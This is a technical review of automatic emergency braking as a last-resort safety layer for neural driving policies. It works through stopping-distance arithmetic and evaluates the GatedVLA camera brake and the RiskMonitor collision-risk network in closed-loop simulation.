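# Emergency braking as a last-resort safety layer for learned driving policies

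## Learned driving policies and emergency braking: terms and stopping distances

A learned driving policy is a neural network that chooses, several times a second, where a self-driving car steers and how fast it goes. Many research systems and some products use one. The network takes in camera images or other sensor data and outputs either a planned path and speed or direct commands for the steering and pedals. If engineers train everything from the sensor input to the planned trajectory as one network, the policy is called an end-to-end planner.

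Automatic emergency braking (AEB), which brakes a car when it predicts an imminent collision, is older and much simpler than a learned driving policy. Carmakers have sold it for well over a decade as a backup for human drivers. The European Union has required it on all new cars since 2024, and the United States will require it on cars and light trucks by September 2029. Several research teams have now used it to back up a neural network, as a last resort when the network fails to slow down.

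### Why a learned policy may not brake

The earliest end-to-end systems turned camera images directly into steering commands. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a move since then towards trajectories, which are lists of positions the car should reach over the next few seconds. A separate controller works out the steering and pedal commands needed to follow them. This helps an emergency brake because software can compare the planned positions with the obstacles ahead and change the plan before the car moves, whereas a steering command alone gives it little to compare.

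Most policies learn by imitation. Engineers record human drivers and train the network to reproduce what the driver did next, penalizing it for the distance between its trajectory and the recorded one. The method is inexpensive because recordings are plentiful, but it teaches braking badly. Human drivers usually brake early, so the recordings contain few examples of a car travelling fast close behind another, and the network has little to copy in that situation. Small errors in its own driving can still lead it there, by carrying it into positions that no recorded driver was in, where its next errors tend to be larger. Researchers use the term covariate shift for this mismatch between the situations in the recordings and those the network encounters.

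Many planners are also trained with a penalty for plans that overlap other road users. But Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, point out that this penalty is one of many loss terms, and that the training data contain few safety-critical situations to learn from. Most of these planners also don't estimate how likely their own plan is to end in a collision.

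A learned policy can also rely on shortcuts. A car moving at 15 m/s usually keeps moving at about that speed, so a network can imitate quite well by continuing its own recent motion. In *GatedVLA with Camera-Based Emergency Braking*, Hiratsuka, Takada and Kawano (2026) replaced every camera image with a black frame and measured how far the policy's predicted position 2.5 seconds ahead lay from the recorded one. The average error rose from 1.03 m to 1.41 m, and the share of predictions that were off by more than 2 m doubled. They take the rise as a sign that the images matter, which is fair, but three quarters of the predictions stayed within 2 m using only the car's past motion and a route point some 25 m ahead. In simulated driving, the same policy hit something in front of it in 90 of 301 runs, and in 68% of those collisions its last plan contained no deceleration. Hiratsuka and colleagues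 suspect, but have not shown, that reliance on the car's own motion is the cause.

Shu, Hong and Guo (2026), in *Guarded Latent TransFuser with a Risk-Aware Decision Layer*, found a related weakness in another imitation-trained planner. The planner kept driving where the human driver had stopped behind a vehicle, and it often pulled away from a standstill before the human did.

### From detection to release

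An emergency braking system goes through much the same steps whatever drives the car. It detects objects ahead with a camera, radar or lidar. It tracks them over several measurements, because a single measurement gives only the distance, not the closing speed, which is the rate at which the gap shrinks. It then predicts whether the car will hit something, most often the lead vehicle, meaning the vehicle ahead on the car's planned path. If the danger passes a threshold, the system brakes, and it must later release the brakes.

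The decision to trigger emergency braking depends mainly on two quantities. Time to collision (TTC) is the gap divided by the closing speed. Required deceleration is the constant deceleration that would bring the closing speed to zero within the remaining gap, or *c*²/(2*d*), where *c* is the closing speed and *d* is the gap. A car closing at 10 m/s on a vehicle 25 m ahead has a TTC of 2.5 s and a required deceleration of 2 m/s², which is gentle braking. If the gap is 10 m instead, the TTC is 1 s and the required deceleration is 5 m/s², the minimum that UN Regulation 152 requires of a car's emergency braking system.

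The brake that Hiratsuka and colleagues built is a small example of the chain from camera image to braking. An off-the-shelf neural network finds road users in the front camera image. The software estimates the distance to each one by projecting the bottom edge of its detection onto a flat ground plane. It then keeps the nearest object within 1.3 m of the planned path and estimates the closing speed from the last second of distances. It brakes mainly when the required deceleration passes a threshold.

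While the car brakes, the old plan's target positions keep moving ahead as if the car had never slowed. If the controller returned to that plan when the brakes were released, it would accelerate hard to catch up, straight at the obstacle for which the car had just braked. Hiratsuka and colleagues therefore hold the speed for a tenth of a second and have the policy compute a new plan.

### How late is too late

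Whether braking can still prevent a collision is mostly arithmetic. A car at speed *v* covers *v* × *t* during the delay *t* before the brakes take hold, and then *v*²/(2*a*) while it brakes at a constant deceleration *a*:

stopping distance = *v* × *t* + *v*²/(2*a*)

A car travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) with a braking delay of 0.4 s and a deceleration of 8 m/s² covers 8 m before it starts to slow and another 25 m before it stops, 33 m in all. These values are realistic for the systems at issue, since Hiratsuka and colleagues allow for 0.4 s of latency and cap braking at 8 m/s². If the obstacle ahead is stationary, a 33 m gap corresponds to a TTC of 1.65 s, and the car will hit the obstacle if braking is triggered any later.

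Suppose the brake triggers 20 m from the obstacle. The delay uses up 8 m and leaves 12 m for braking. The square of the impact speed is then 20² − 2 × 8 × 12 = 208, so the car hits the obstacle at about 14.4 m/s, or 52 km/h. To stop in those 12 m, it would have to decelerate at 16.7 m/s², roughly double what its brakes can deliver. The car has three fifths of the distance it needs but loses only 28% of its speed, because a car under constant braking loses most of its speed in the last metres before it stops. Kinetic energy is proportional to the square of speed, so the late braking still reduces the car's energy to 52% of its initial value.

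The same formula gives the latest useful trigger at other speeds, for a standing obstacle and the same 0.4 s delay:

| Speed | Distance needed at 8 m/s² | TTC | Distance needed at 5 m/s² | TTC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s (36 km/h) | 10 m | 1.0 s | 14 m | 1.4 s |
| 20 m/s (72 km/h) | 33 m | 1.65 s | 48 m | 2.4 s |
| 30 m/s (108 km/h) | 68 m | 2.3 s | 102 m | 3.4 s |

The TTC at which the car must react is *t* + *v*/(2*a*), which grows with speed. A fixed limit of 1.5 s therefore leaves a comfortable margin in town but is far too late on a motorway. If the obstacle is a vehicle moving ahead at a steady speed, the closing speed replaces *v*, so the car can react much later than it could when approaching a stationary queue. If the vehicle ahead is also braking, the car needs more room than the formula gives.

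Hiratsuka and colleagues' tracker needs six distance measurements, taken ten times a second, to calculate a closing speed. When an object suddenly comes into view, collecting them takes half a second, during which a vehicle moving at 20 m/s travels 10 m. The 0.4 s begins only after that.

### Slowing along the path, or changing it

A planned trajectory can be split into a path, which is where the car goes, and a timetable, which is when it reaches each point. *Lao Siji* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses this split in its system, where a network supplies the path and a layer of fixed rules sets the timing along it. The brake of Hiratsuka and colleagues also acts on the timetable. Such a brake is a weak intervention, meaning that it can only slow the car along the path the policy has already chosen.

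A stronger layer can replace the trajectory. *AXE* (Lim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses a network to score a fixed set of candidate trajectories and filters out those that look likely to hit something or leave the road. The car may then take a different path, whereas a weak intervention would only have slowed it down on the same path. Some layers may also steer around an obstacle once it is too late to stop. But a layer that picks a new path has to determine where it is safe to go, which is much harder than detecting that something is in the way. Shu and colleagues use both kinds of rule in one system, which shortens a plan that runs into a lead vehicle and replaces a plan that leaves the road with the nearest one that stays on it.

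Gao and colleagues ran five planners that had never trained in closed loop through 433 simulated scenes and sorted the failed scenes by cause. Lateral failures, in which the car left the road or strayed too far from its route, made up 52% to 68% of the failures, depending on the planner. At-fault front collisions made up 15% to 25%. For these planners, a brake that only prevented those collisions would have left at least three quarters of the failures.

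### The part that drives and the part that checks

The idea of putting a simple safety function behind a complicated driver predates today's planners. In *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation*, Koopman and Wagner (2016) proposed splitting a vehicle's software into an "actuator" and a monitor. The actuator here is the machine-learning driving software, not brake hardware. It usually works but may sometimes be unsafe. The monitor is conventional software that enforces a safety envelope, a set of limits such as a top speed, and shuts the actuator down if it exceeds a limit. All the safety requirements are assigned to the monitor, which is meant to keep a fault in the actuator from causing anything worse than bad driving. They had used an over-speed shutdown of this kind on an unmanned vehicle.

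Koopman and Wagner argued for a safety monitor partly because showing that a self-driving fleet is safe through testing alone would take so many miles. They estimated that New York's medallion taxis drive about 941 million miles a year and had seven crashes in 2015 that killed or seriously injured someone, or one per 134 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that a self-driving fleet does at least as well, a developer would need about 401 million test miles without such a crash. They argued that existing methods for safety-critical software can be applied to a small monitor with a clear specification, even if they can't be applied to the learned part.

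Because a car at speed cannot just switch off, a safing mission uses a few seconds of very simple driving to bring it to the roadside or to a stop in its lane. Emergency braking is about the simplest safing mission.

Xiong and colleagues define a monitor slightly more narrowly, as a component that only assesses whether a planned trajectory is dangerous. A separate rule determines how the car reacts. This narrower meaning is more useful for comparing systems, since the same monitor can trigger a full stop, a gentle slowdown or a change of plan. Under this definition, an emergency brake is a monitor combined with one fixed reaction.

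Koopman and Wagner wanted a monitor free of machine learning, but most recent systems do not meet that condition. Hiratsuka and colleagues use fixed rules to decide when to brake, but the distances come from a neural network. Xiong and colleagues use a neural network as the monitor, and it reads the internal outputs of the planner it checks. This allows common-cause failure, in which one fault, such as an object that neither part detects, defeats both the policy and its safety layer.

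None of this proves that these systems are safe. Guan and colleagues conclude that most public work on end-to-end driving offers empirical improvements, such as an added braking module, and that formal verification of such policies is far less developed. Shu and colleagues write that their braking rules do not replace a safety case, the documented argument that a system is safe enough for its use.

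### False and missed activations

An emergency brake can go wrong in two ways. A false activation is braking when no collision would have occurred. A missed activation is braking too late, or not at all, when timely braking would have prevented a collision. Engineers often report these errors in terms of precision, the share of alarms that are correct, and recall, the share of real dangers that trigger an alarm.

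Nearly every setting that makes the brake act sooner also makes it more likely to act when it shouldn't. Hiratsuka and colleagues measured this tradeoff on recordings of their simulated drives. Their first version watched a strip reaching 1.6 m to each side of the planned path and reacted to a required deceleration of 2 m/s². It braked at least a second before impact in 38 of 41 front collisions, but it also braked in 29 of 46 drives in which nothing went wrong, mostly for cars parked at the kerb. The version they settled on uses a narrower strip, a higher threshold and a tighter estimate of each detected object's width. It braked at least a second before impact in only 29 of the 41 collisions, and it still braked needlessly in 19 of 62 clean drives.

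High precision is harder to achieve on real roads because real dangers are rare. In an invented example, a car meets one imminent collision every 100,000 km, and its emergency brake activates for every one but also activates wrongly once every 10,000 km. Its recall is 100%, but its precision is about 9% because ten of every eleven activations are false. Field data are needed to establish how often production brakes activate wrongly.

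False activations also cause harm. Guan and colleagues warn that a brake that triggers too often causes discomfort and risks rear-end collisions, and that a safety layer can leave a car stuck in place. They add that a system can have a low collision count even when its policy drives badly, because the brake keeps preventing crashes. They therefore want authors to publish the trigger conditions, how often the layer intervenes, and how much it reduces progress and comfort.

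### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

In an open-loop test, the policy receives recorded sensor data, and its plans don't affect what it receives next. Small errors can build up only in a closed-loop test, where the car's actions change what its sensors pick up afterwards. *Model-Based Policy Adaptation for Closed-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, a 2025 paper, shows this effect in UniAD, a well-known end-to-end planner. When UniAD drove in closed loop, its prediction error became much larger and grew with the length of the forecast.

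Planners can also rank differently in open-loop and closed-loop tests. On NAVSIM, an open-loop benchmark that scores plans against recorded drives, DrivoR scored 93.7 out of 100, the highest of the planners that Gao and colleagues compared. The unmodified model from openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, scored 82.0. In closed loop, openpilot scored slightly higher than DrivoR, 0.377 out of 1 against 0.349, though the comparison is imperfect because openpilot ran with Gao and colleagues' own speed rules.

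The difference matters even more for an emergency brake. Alarms can be counted in an open-loop replay, as the 38 and 29 above were, but because the car never brakes in the recording, the replay can't show whether braking would have avoided a collision or whether the car behind would have stopped in time.

### AlpaSim

Three of the 2026 systems with braking rules ran in the same closed-loop simulator, AlpaSim: GatedVLA (Hiratsuka et al.), Lao Siji (Gao et al.) and GuardLTF (Shu et al.). NVIDIA released AlpaSim as open source, initially with about 900 scenes of 20 seconds each.

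According to *OpenLongTail* (2026), software turns the recording of a real drive into a three-dimensional model of the scene that can be rendered from new viewpoints, and adds a ground surface and a map for checking collisions and road edges. The simulator renders images from virtual cameras at the car's current position and passes them to the policy. The policy returns a plan, the simulator's controller follows it, and the simulator renders new images from the car's new position. This cycle repeats ten times a second, according to *Argus* (2026).

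Most of the results come from a competition, NVIDIA's *AlpaSim E2E Closed Loop Challenge* (2026), which had two tracks. The PAI-AV track uses scenes of about 20 seconds from nine countries. The nuPlan track uses much shorter scenes, in which the simulator replays part of a recorded drive and then the policy drives for 5 seconds. The organisers ranked entries on private scenes. Teams also ran their own tests on public scenes, and these results call for some caution because Gao and colleagues chose their final system on the same 433 scenes they report, and Hiratsuka and colleagues tuned their brake on the 150 scenes they used to evaluate it.

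A scene scores zero if the car has an at-fault collision, leaves the road, or strays 4 m or more sideways from the route. Otherwise the score is the smaller of *p*/0.8 and 1, where *p* is the car's progress divided by that of the recorded drive. A car that covers 60% of the recorded distance without incident gets 0.75, and one that covers 80% gets full marks. An at-fault collision is a front or side impact, and *Grounding What Shapes the Plan* (2026) uses the same definition. Being hit from behind only ends the car's progress in that scene. In October 2026 NVIDIA corrected a fault that had recorded false lateral failures, and re-evaluated the existing results.

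The score penalises braking only lightly. A car can lose a fifth of its progress without penalty, and being struck from behind lowers its score only a little. Hiratsuka and colleagues acknowledge that the metric rewards conservative braking. The other road users also replay their recorded movements whatever the tested car does. If the tested car brakes hard, a real driver behind it would usually brake as well, but the replayed vehicle continues as recorded. The number of rear-end collisions in AlpaSim is therefore a poor guide to the number on a real road.

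## GatedVLA: a camera-based emergency brake on a vision-language driving model

GatedVLA, which Hiratsuka and colleagues built for the 2026 AlpaSim challenge, puts a small rule-based emergency brake behind a large learned driving policy. The team drove the same 150 simulated scenes with and without the brake. With it, the number of scenes with an at-fault collision fell from 34 to 11, averaged over two runs. The driving score improved by much less, from 0.517 to 0.599 out of 1, partly because a brake can't help a car that is drifting off the road.

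### The policy

The policy is a vision-language-action model, which combines a network that relates images to text with one that outputs driving commands. The image-and-text network comes from *Qwen-Drive-1.0* (2026), a model with about four billion parameters that the Qwen team and Huazhong University of Science and Technology adapted to driving. Hiratsuka and colleagues trained their own command network on top of it.

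Every half second, the policy makes a new plan from two front-camera images, the car's recent motion and a target point 25 m along the route. Each plan has 25 pairs of acceleration and curvature values, one for each tenth of a second, which give the car's path and speed for the next 2.5 seconds. The "gate" in the name is a learned mask that limits how much of the image the command network can use. The mask raised the mean score from 0.479 to 0.517, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.018 to +0.093, so the gain may be due to chance. All the runs with the brake use the masked policy, so the fair comparison is with the masked policy driving without the brake.

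Before building the brake, the team examined 178 front collisions from five sets of runs. The car's median speed at impact was 11.9 m/s (43 km/h). The car's own motion gave little warning of a crash. It had gained more than 2 m/s in 35% of the three-second periods before a collision, compared with 25% of ordinary three-second periods. A general limit on acceleration would have been simpler than a brake, but it would mostly have slowed the car when nothing was wrong. The brake therefore had to detect obstacles from the camera image, because the challenge gives the driving software no list of nearby vehicles.

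### From the camera image to a gap

The brake runs every tenth of a second, so it can act several times between one plan and the next. It first runs RT-DETRv2, a ready-made object detector trained on everyday photographs. It then keeps detections with a confidence above 0.5 in seven classes: person, bicycle, car, motorcycle, bus, train and truck. These classes do not cover fallen loads, concrete barriers or deer.

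The detector is separate from the policy's network, so it may detect a car that the policy does not respond to. But both use the same front camera, so glare or dirt on the lens could blind the policy and the brake together, a common-cause failure.

To estimate distance, the software takes seven points along the middle 40% of the bottom edge of each detected box and projects them onto a flat ground plane. This works if the bottom of the box is where the wheels meet the road and the road is level. The method is sensitive to slopes. With a camera 1.5 m above the road, a car 40 m ahead on ground 40 cm higher would seem about 55 m away, so the brake would act late.

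The software then looks for the nearest obstacle within 1.3 m of either side of the planned path and measures the gap *d* along the path from the front bumper. The plan covers only 2.5 seconds, or 25 m at 10 m/s, so the software extends the path in a straight line to 80 m. In a bend, the extended part can lie off the road or in another lane.

The tracker computes the closing speed *c* by fitting a straight line to the last second of gap measurements. It discards its history and starts again if the detector loses the object or the measured gap jumps by more than 4 m.

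### The braking formula

Two quantities then decide whether the car brakes. The first is the distance *g* that is really available for braking:

*g* = *d* − 2.5 m − 0.4 s × *c*

The 2.5 m is the space the car should leave in front of the obstacle, and 0.4 s × *c* is the distance lost before the brakes take hold. The required deceleration follows from *g*:

*a*_req = *c*² / (2 max(*g*, 0.1 m))

The lower limit of 0.1 m keeps the formula from dividing by zero or a negative number when the car is already too close. The brake acts if *a*_req exceeds 3 m/s² or if *g* is zero or less.

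If the gap is 30 m and the car is closing at 12 m/s, *g* is 30 − 2.5 − 4.8 = 22.7 m. *a*_req is then 144 / 45.4, or about 3.2 m/s², just above the trigger. Without the two deductions, *a*_req would be 2.4 m/s² and would not trigger braking.

Once triggered, the brake sets a deceleration of 1.2 times *a*_req, limited to between 3 and 8 m/s². The car slows towards the obstacle's estimated speed, so it brakes to a standstill only if the obstacle is stationary. In the example, the deceleration is 3.8 m/s². If the car held this deceleration after the 0.4 s delay, it would stop closing on the obstacle with about 6 m to spare.

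A milder rule applies when the time to collision falls below 3 s: the car may not accelerate, though it need not slow down. Solving the formula for *d* shows how the two rules relate:

| Closing speed | Gap at which the car brakes | Time to collision at that gap | Gap at which it may no longer accelerate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | 8.7 m | 1.7 s | 15 m |
| 10 m/s | 23 m | 2.3 s | 30 m |
| 15 m/s | 46 m | 3.1 s | 45 m |
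| 20 m/s | 77 m | 3.9 s | 60 m |

At closing speeds above about 15 m/s, the supposedly milder rule triggers later than the braking, so it matters only at lower speeds. The table also shows that the system brakes early and fairly gently. At 20 m/s it would start braking 77 m from a stationary car, although full braking would need only 33 m.

At motorway speeds, the camera method detects a stationary vehicle too late for the car to stop. A car travelling at 30 m/s can detect the vehicle at 80 m at best, and it covers 15 m while the tracker collects its six measurements. That leaves 65 m, but the car needs 68 m to stop. By the formula from the previous section, it would hit the vehicle at about 7 m/s.

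The brake does not change the steering path. For each future moment, it compares the distance the plan would cover with the distance the braking ramp allows, and sends the car to the nearer point. If the policy is already braking harder than the ramp, the car follows the policy's plan. Once the danger has passed, the policy makes a new plan.

The detector adds little computing overhead. It took about 38 milliseconds per image on a busy graphics processor and needs about 0.2 GB of memory, compared with nearly 12 GB for the policy.

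### Results over two runs

Hiratsuka and colleagues took their 150 scenes from a public validation set and ran each version of the system through them twice, on two types of graphics processor.

| | No brake, run 1 | No brake, run 2 | Brake, run 1 | Brake, run 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At-fault collisions | 35 | 33 | 12 | 10 |
| Left the road | 22 | 23 | 27 | 31 |
| Strayed too far from the route | 12 | 8 | 11 | 13 |
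| Hit from behind | 15 | 15 | 25 | 23 |
| Mean score | 0.499 | 0.534 | 0.607 | 0.591 |

At-fault collisions fell substantially in both runs, but the evidence that the brake improved the overall score is weaker. Averaged over the two runs, the brake raised the score by 0.082, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.023 to 0.143. In a sign test, which ignores the size of each change, 41 scenes improved and 28 got worse. If the brake made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur about 15% of the time (p = 0.15).

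The two tests can give different results because many of the improvements are large. A scene that changes from a collision to a clean drive gains a full point, whereas a scene in which the car is hit from behind loses about a third of a point on average. The mean is the better guide to the score, but the sign test shows that many scenes got worse.

In run 1 the gain was 0.108, with 37 scenes improving and 14 getting worse. In run 2 it was only 0.057, with an interval from −0.024 to +0.137. The brake reduced the score lost to at-fault collisions by 0.153 in both runs, but the score lost to lateral failures rose by 0.026 in run 1 and by 0.088 in run 2.

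Some of this is noise. The policy without a brake scored 0.035 higher in run 2 than in run 1, and its score changed in 38 of the 150 scenes. The hardware also changed between the runs, so the team can't tell how much of the difference is due to chance.

A version that runs the detector five times a second instead of ten, and needs three measurements instead of six, scored 0.590 in a single run, with 13 at-fault collisions. Halving the detection rate made no difference within the precision of this experiment.

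### What happened to the 35 collision scenes

The brake's effect is clearest in a scene-by-scene comparison of run 1, where the model ran with and without the brake on the same hardware. Rows give the outcome without the brake, and columns give the outcome with it.

| Without brake | Left road | Collision | Left route | Rear-ended | Short progress | Full score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
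| Left road | 19 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 22 |
| At-fault collision | 2 | 9 | 2 | 11 | 2 | 9 | 35 |
| Left route | 3 | 0 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 12 |
| Rear-ended | 1 | 0 | 1 | 11 | 2 | 0 | 15 |
| Short progress | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Full score | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 56 | 65 |

Of the 35 scenes that had ended in an at-fault collision, 9 still did. Another 9 received full marks, and 2 finished safely but with too little progress. In 4 scenes, the car avoided the collision but then left the road or the route. In the remaining 11, another vehicle hit the car from behind.

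The brake removed 26 of 35 at-fault collisions, but only 11 of those 26 scenes ended without some other failure. In another 11, the car was rear-ended, and these scenes account for a good part of the higher score. With the brake on, a rear-ended scene still earned about 0.68 on average, so if these 11 were typical, they added about 7 points to a net gain of about 16 over the 150 scenes. The value of those 7 points depends on whether a real driver behind the car would have stopped.

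The brake also appears to have made some scenes worse. Of the scenes that earned full marks without it, three became at-fault collisions, four became lateral failures and two became rear-end collisions. A single pair of runs can't show which of these nine failures the brake caused, because 54 of the 150 scenes changed score when the team ran the braked system a second time with the same software.

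### Fewer false alarms, more missed obstacles

The team chose the brake's settings by replaying recorded drives. The first version often braked needlessly for parked cars. When a parked car was seen at an angle, its detection box was much wider than the part of the car touching the ground, and the corner of the box reached into the moving car's path.

The team therefore used only the middle of the box's bottom edge and narrowed the corridor. These are some of the settings they compared, with the first version at the top:

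| Part of box edge used | Corridor on each side | Trigger | Front collisions with braking at least 1 s before | Clean drives with needless braking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all | 1.6 m | 2 m/s² | 38 of 41 | 29 of 46 |
| all | 1.6 m | 3 m/s² | 36 of 41 | 38 of 62 |
| middle 70% | 1.45 m | 3 m/s² | 34 of 41 | 24 of 62 |
| middle 40% (deployed) | 1.3 m | 3 m/s² | 29 of 41 | 19 of 62 |
| middle 40% | 1.3 m | 4 m/s² | 29 of 41 | 17 of 62 |

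The deployed version cut the share of clean drives with needless braking from 63% in the first version to 31%, but it also lost 9 of the 38 timely activations. The version in the last row did slightly better than the deployed one, with as many timely activations and two fewer false ones, though its higher trigger makes the car brake later and harder.

A rate of 31% is still very high. The scenes last about 20 seconds each, so the 62 clean drives amount to about 20 minutes of driving. The brake acted needlessly in 19 of those drives, or roughly once a minute. Most of these activations must have been short, because they add up to about 16 seconds. They did almost no harm in the simulator, but few passengers would accept a car that did this on a real road.

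The count of 29 out of 41 also needs careful interpretation, because one second is enough to stop for a stationary obstacle at 10 m/s with full braking, but not at 20 m/s, where the car needs 1.65 s.

### The 12 collisions that remained

The team inspected the 12 at-fault collisions left in run 1 by hand. Half of them trace back to the narrow corridor.

| Cause | Scenes | What happened |
|---|---|---|
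| Obstacle outside the corridor | 6 | Obstacles mostly about 2 m to one side entered the corridor too late or never |
| Other vehicle came from the side or behind | 2 | A crossing bus, and a vehicle overtaking from the rear left |
| Distance estimate stuck at close range | 2 | The tracker registered no closing speed, and the car made low-speed contact |
| Braking too late or incomplete | 2 | In one scene the tracker reset, and in the other the car almost stopped |

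Simple geometry explains the six corridor cases. Two cars that are each 1.8 m wide, one behind the other, will touch if their centre lines are less than 1.8 m apart. The middle 40% of the rear of the car ahead reaches only 0.36 m from its centre line, so it enters a 1.3 m corridor only when the centre lines are within about 1.66 m. A car offset by 1.7 m is therefore in the way, but the brake does not count it as an obstacle. The original settings would have counted the same car at offsets of up to 2.5 m, where the two cars would pass with 0.7 m to spare, so narrowing the corridor reduced needless braking but made the brake miss some collisions.

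In five of the six cases the trigger condition was never met, and in the sixth it was met only 0.3 s before impact. The car hit one nearly stationary obstacle at 21.7 m/s (78 km/h), having barely slowed. With a 2 m corridor and the full width of the box, the brake would have detected most of these obstacles earlier, but the false alarms would have returned. A better fix would be to estimate each vehicle's true width and position and compare its outline with the space the car will sweep through, although a flat-ground projection from a single camera is a weak basis for those estimates.

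At close range, the estimated distance to the vehicle in front stopped shrinking at about 4.4 m. The calculated closing speed and required deceleration then came out as zero or less. Hiratsuka and colleagues suspect, but did not verify, that the tested car's own bonnet hid the other vehicle's wheels. A sensor that measures distance directly would not need the wheels to be visible.

In one of the two late-braking scenes, a jump in the distance estimate made the tracker restart, and the car braked only half a second before impact. In the other, the brake worked almost as intended, slowing the car from 9.2 to 0.7 m/s before it touched the obstacle. The scorer counts that contact the same as a full-speed crash, so the collision count understates the brake's effect in this scene.

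That was an exception, however. The team separately counted runs in which the first incident was a front collision, though its count does not exactly match the scorer's. The brake reduced these from 77 to 28 in 300 runs, but the median impact speed fell only from 10.9 to 9.1 m/s. The remaining collisions were still fast, which fits the evidence that the brake often failed to detect the obstacle at all.

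### Most of the remaining loss is lateral

In run 1 the braked system lost 0.393 points per scene against a perfect score:

| Cause of lost score | Without brake | With brake |
|---|---|---|
| At-fault collisions | 0.233 | 0.080 |
| Leaving the road | 0.147 | 0.180 |
| Straying too far from the route | 0.080 | 0.073 |
| Being hit from behind | 0.038 | 0.054 |
| Short progress | 0.002 | 0.005 |

Leaving the road and straying from the route together lowered the score by 0.253, nearly two thirds of the total loss. Even if the brake had prevented every at-fault collision and each of those scenes had then received full marks, the score would have risen only from 0.607 to 0.687.

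Off-road scenes rose from 22 to 27 with the brake, but the details suggest that braking did not upset the car's steering. Of the 27 scenes, 19 had also ended off the road without the brake, and the car braked harder than 2 m/s² in the last three seconds in only 3. In 18 of the 27, its heading changed by less than 15 degrees over that time, which suggests a slow drift, and the sampled videos often show the plan edging towards the right shoulder. Another 2 of the 27 had ended in collisions without the brake. In those scenes, the brake let the policy drive further, and it then left the road.

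Hiratsuka and colleagues considered but left out a similar safety rule for steering, which would raise an alarm when the car strayed too far from the centre of its route. In a replay with the limit at 1 m, the rule caught 19 of 38 lateral failures at least a second ahead but also raised an alarm in 30 of 70 clean drives. The median off-road failure happened only 0.67 m from the route, a distance the car often reached in drives that went well. Distance from the route is therefore not as distinct a sign of danger as an obstacle in the corridor, and a useful steering guard would need data on where the edge of the road is.

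### Tuning on the test scenes

The team tuned the brake on the same scenes used to evaluate it, and they acknowledge that the gains may be smaller on new ones. The bias is probably modest, because they adjusted only a handful of thresholds, which makes it hard to fit 150 scenes closely, and they used detections from recorded drives rather than the final score. However, they narrowed the corridor because of parked cars in these scenes, so streets with wider vehicles, steeper hills or different parking habits might need other settings.

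NVIDIA warns that scores from local runs are not directly comparable with its official leaderboard. The 0.599 is therefore best read against the 0.517 from the same 150 scenes, not as a measure of how well the system drives in general. The challenge's private scenes offered a cleaner test, and the team submitted the policy with the brake running at ten detections a second, with it running at five, and without it.

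### Would the car behind have stopped?

The number of scenes in run 1 where the car was rear-ended rose from 15 to 25. In 11 of the 14 new cases, the car had previously hit something itself. A replayed follower will drive into any car that falls far enough behind the original human driver's position. Gao and colleagues had the same problem in their own entry, where a replayed follower hit a car that stopped correctly but set off late.

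Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AETHER*, measured how much difference replay makes. They ran four existing planners through 55 reconstructed scenes, up to three times each, with both replayed and reactive traffic. A reactive vehicle follows its recorded path and speed until something blocks the way, then brakes according to a standard car-following formula.

Across 656 pairs of runs, collisions that were not the tested car's fault fell from 195 with replayed traffic to 9 with reactive traffic. Of those 195, 98% were rear-end collisions. At-fault collisions rose from 113 to 139, but the confidence interval for that change includes zero.

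This is strong evidence that replay greatly inflates rear-end counts, and that most of the extra rear-end collisions in GatedVLA's results would disappear if the followers could react. It doesn't test GatedVLA directly, though, because none of the four planners had its brake. The tested car had braked harder than 4 m/s² in the two seconds before only 6% of the replayed rear-end collisions. Most happened because the car was driving more slowly than the recorded human. GatedVLA's brake can command up to 8 m/s², and AETHER has few cases of such hard braking.

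The reactive drivers in AETHER also respond unusually quickly, adjusting to the latest positions at every quarter-second step with no added reaction time. Suppose two cars are travelling at 15 m/s, 18 m apart, and the one in front brakes at 8 m/s². A follower who brakes equally hard after one second stops with 3 m to spare, but one who takes a second and a half to react hits the car in front. So does a follower who reacts in one second but brakes at only 6 m/s².

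Li and colleagues state that they have not tested their reactive traffic against real driving. Other simulators may make collisions even easier to avoid. Baidu's *Apollo World* (2026) trains its simulated road users with a heavy penalty for collisions and uses a backup planner to replace moves that would cause one. Tests with such traffic could miss some of the rear-end collisions that would happen with inattentive human drivers.

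Replay may also distort the at-fault count. AlpaSim stops scoring at the first collision, so a car struck from behind cannot hit anything later in the scene. Some of the 11 former collision scenes that ended this way might have produced a front collision if the follower had stopped. Even if all 11 had, the count would still have fallen from 35 to 23, rather than to 12, so this effect can't explain most of the drop. But the brake's true benefit could be smaller than the simulator suggests, and its harm to following traffic is probably smaller too. Settling both points would require running GatedVLA among followers that react with realistic delays.

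## RiskMonitor: braking on a collision risk read from the planner itself

RiskMonitor, which Xiong and colleagues earlier called CATPlan, is a small neural network that uses the internal features of an end-to-end planner to estimate whether the current plan leads to a collision. It fills the monitor role that Koopman and Wagner described and, unlike GatedVLA's brake, uses neither a second object detector nor a corridor along the planned path. When Xiong and colleagues made the car stop whenever the estimate passed a threshold, the collision rate of the planner UniAD fell from 63.9% to 23.7% in a simulator of dangerous situations. Danger is far more common in that simulator than on any road, and this difference strongly affects how often such a brake would act wrongly.

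### Loss prediction

Training adjusts a network to reduce its loss, a number that measures its error on each example. A car can't compute this loss on the road because it depends on the right answer, which for a collision includes where the other road users will be over the next three seconds. Loss prediction trains a second network to estimate the loss from the first network's internal features, which are available while driving.

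Xiong and colleagues train RiskMonitor to predict whether a plan from a planner like UniAD is dangerous. They freeze the planner, run it on recorded drives, and store its plans and features. To label the plans, they use only one of the planner's many training losses, the collision loss, which is positive if a plan comes too close to another road user. They calculate this loss using what the other road users actually did, and label the plan dangerous if the loss is positive.

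RiskMonitor predicts a yes or no rather than the size of the loss because the size reflects how much the vehicles' outlines overlap, not how fast they collide. Scraping slowly along the side of a bus could produce a larger loss than clipping its corner at high speed.

The "collision" label covers any plan that passes within 1 m of a road user, so "dangerous plan" is a better name. In the main test, 7.4% to 8.1% of plans get this label, although the human drivers in those recordings had no collisions. A planner makes a new plan at every step, so many of these plans would never have become crashes.

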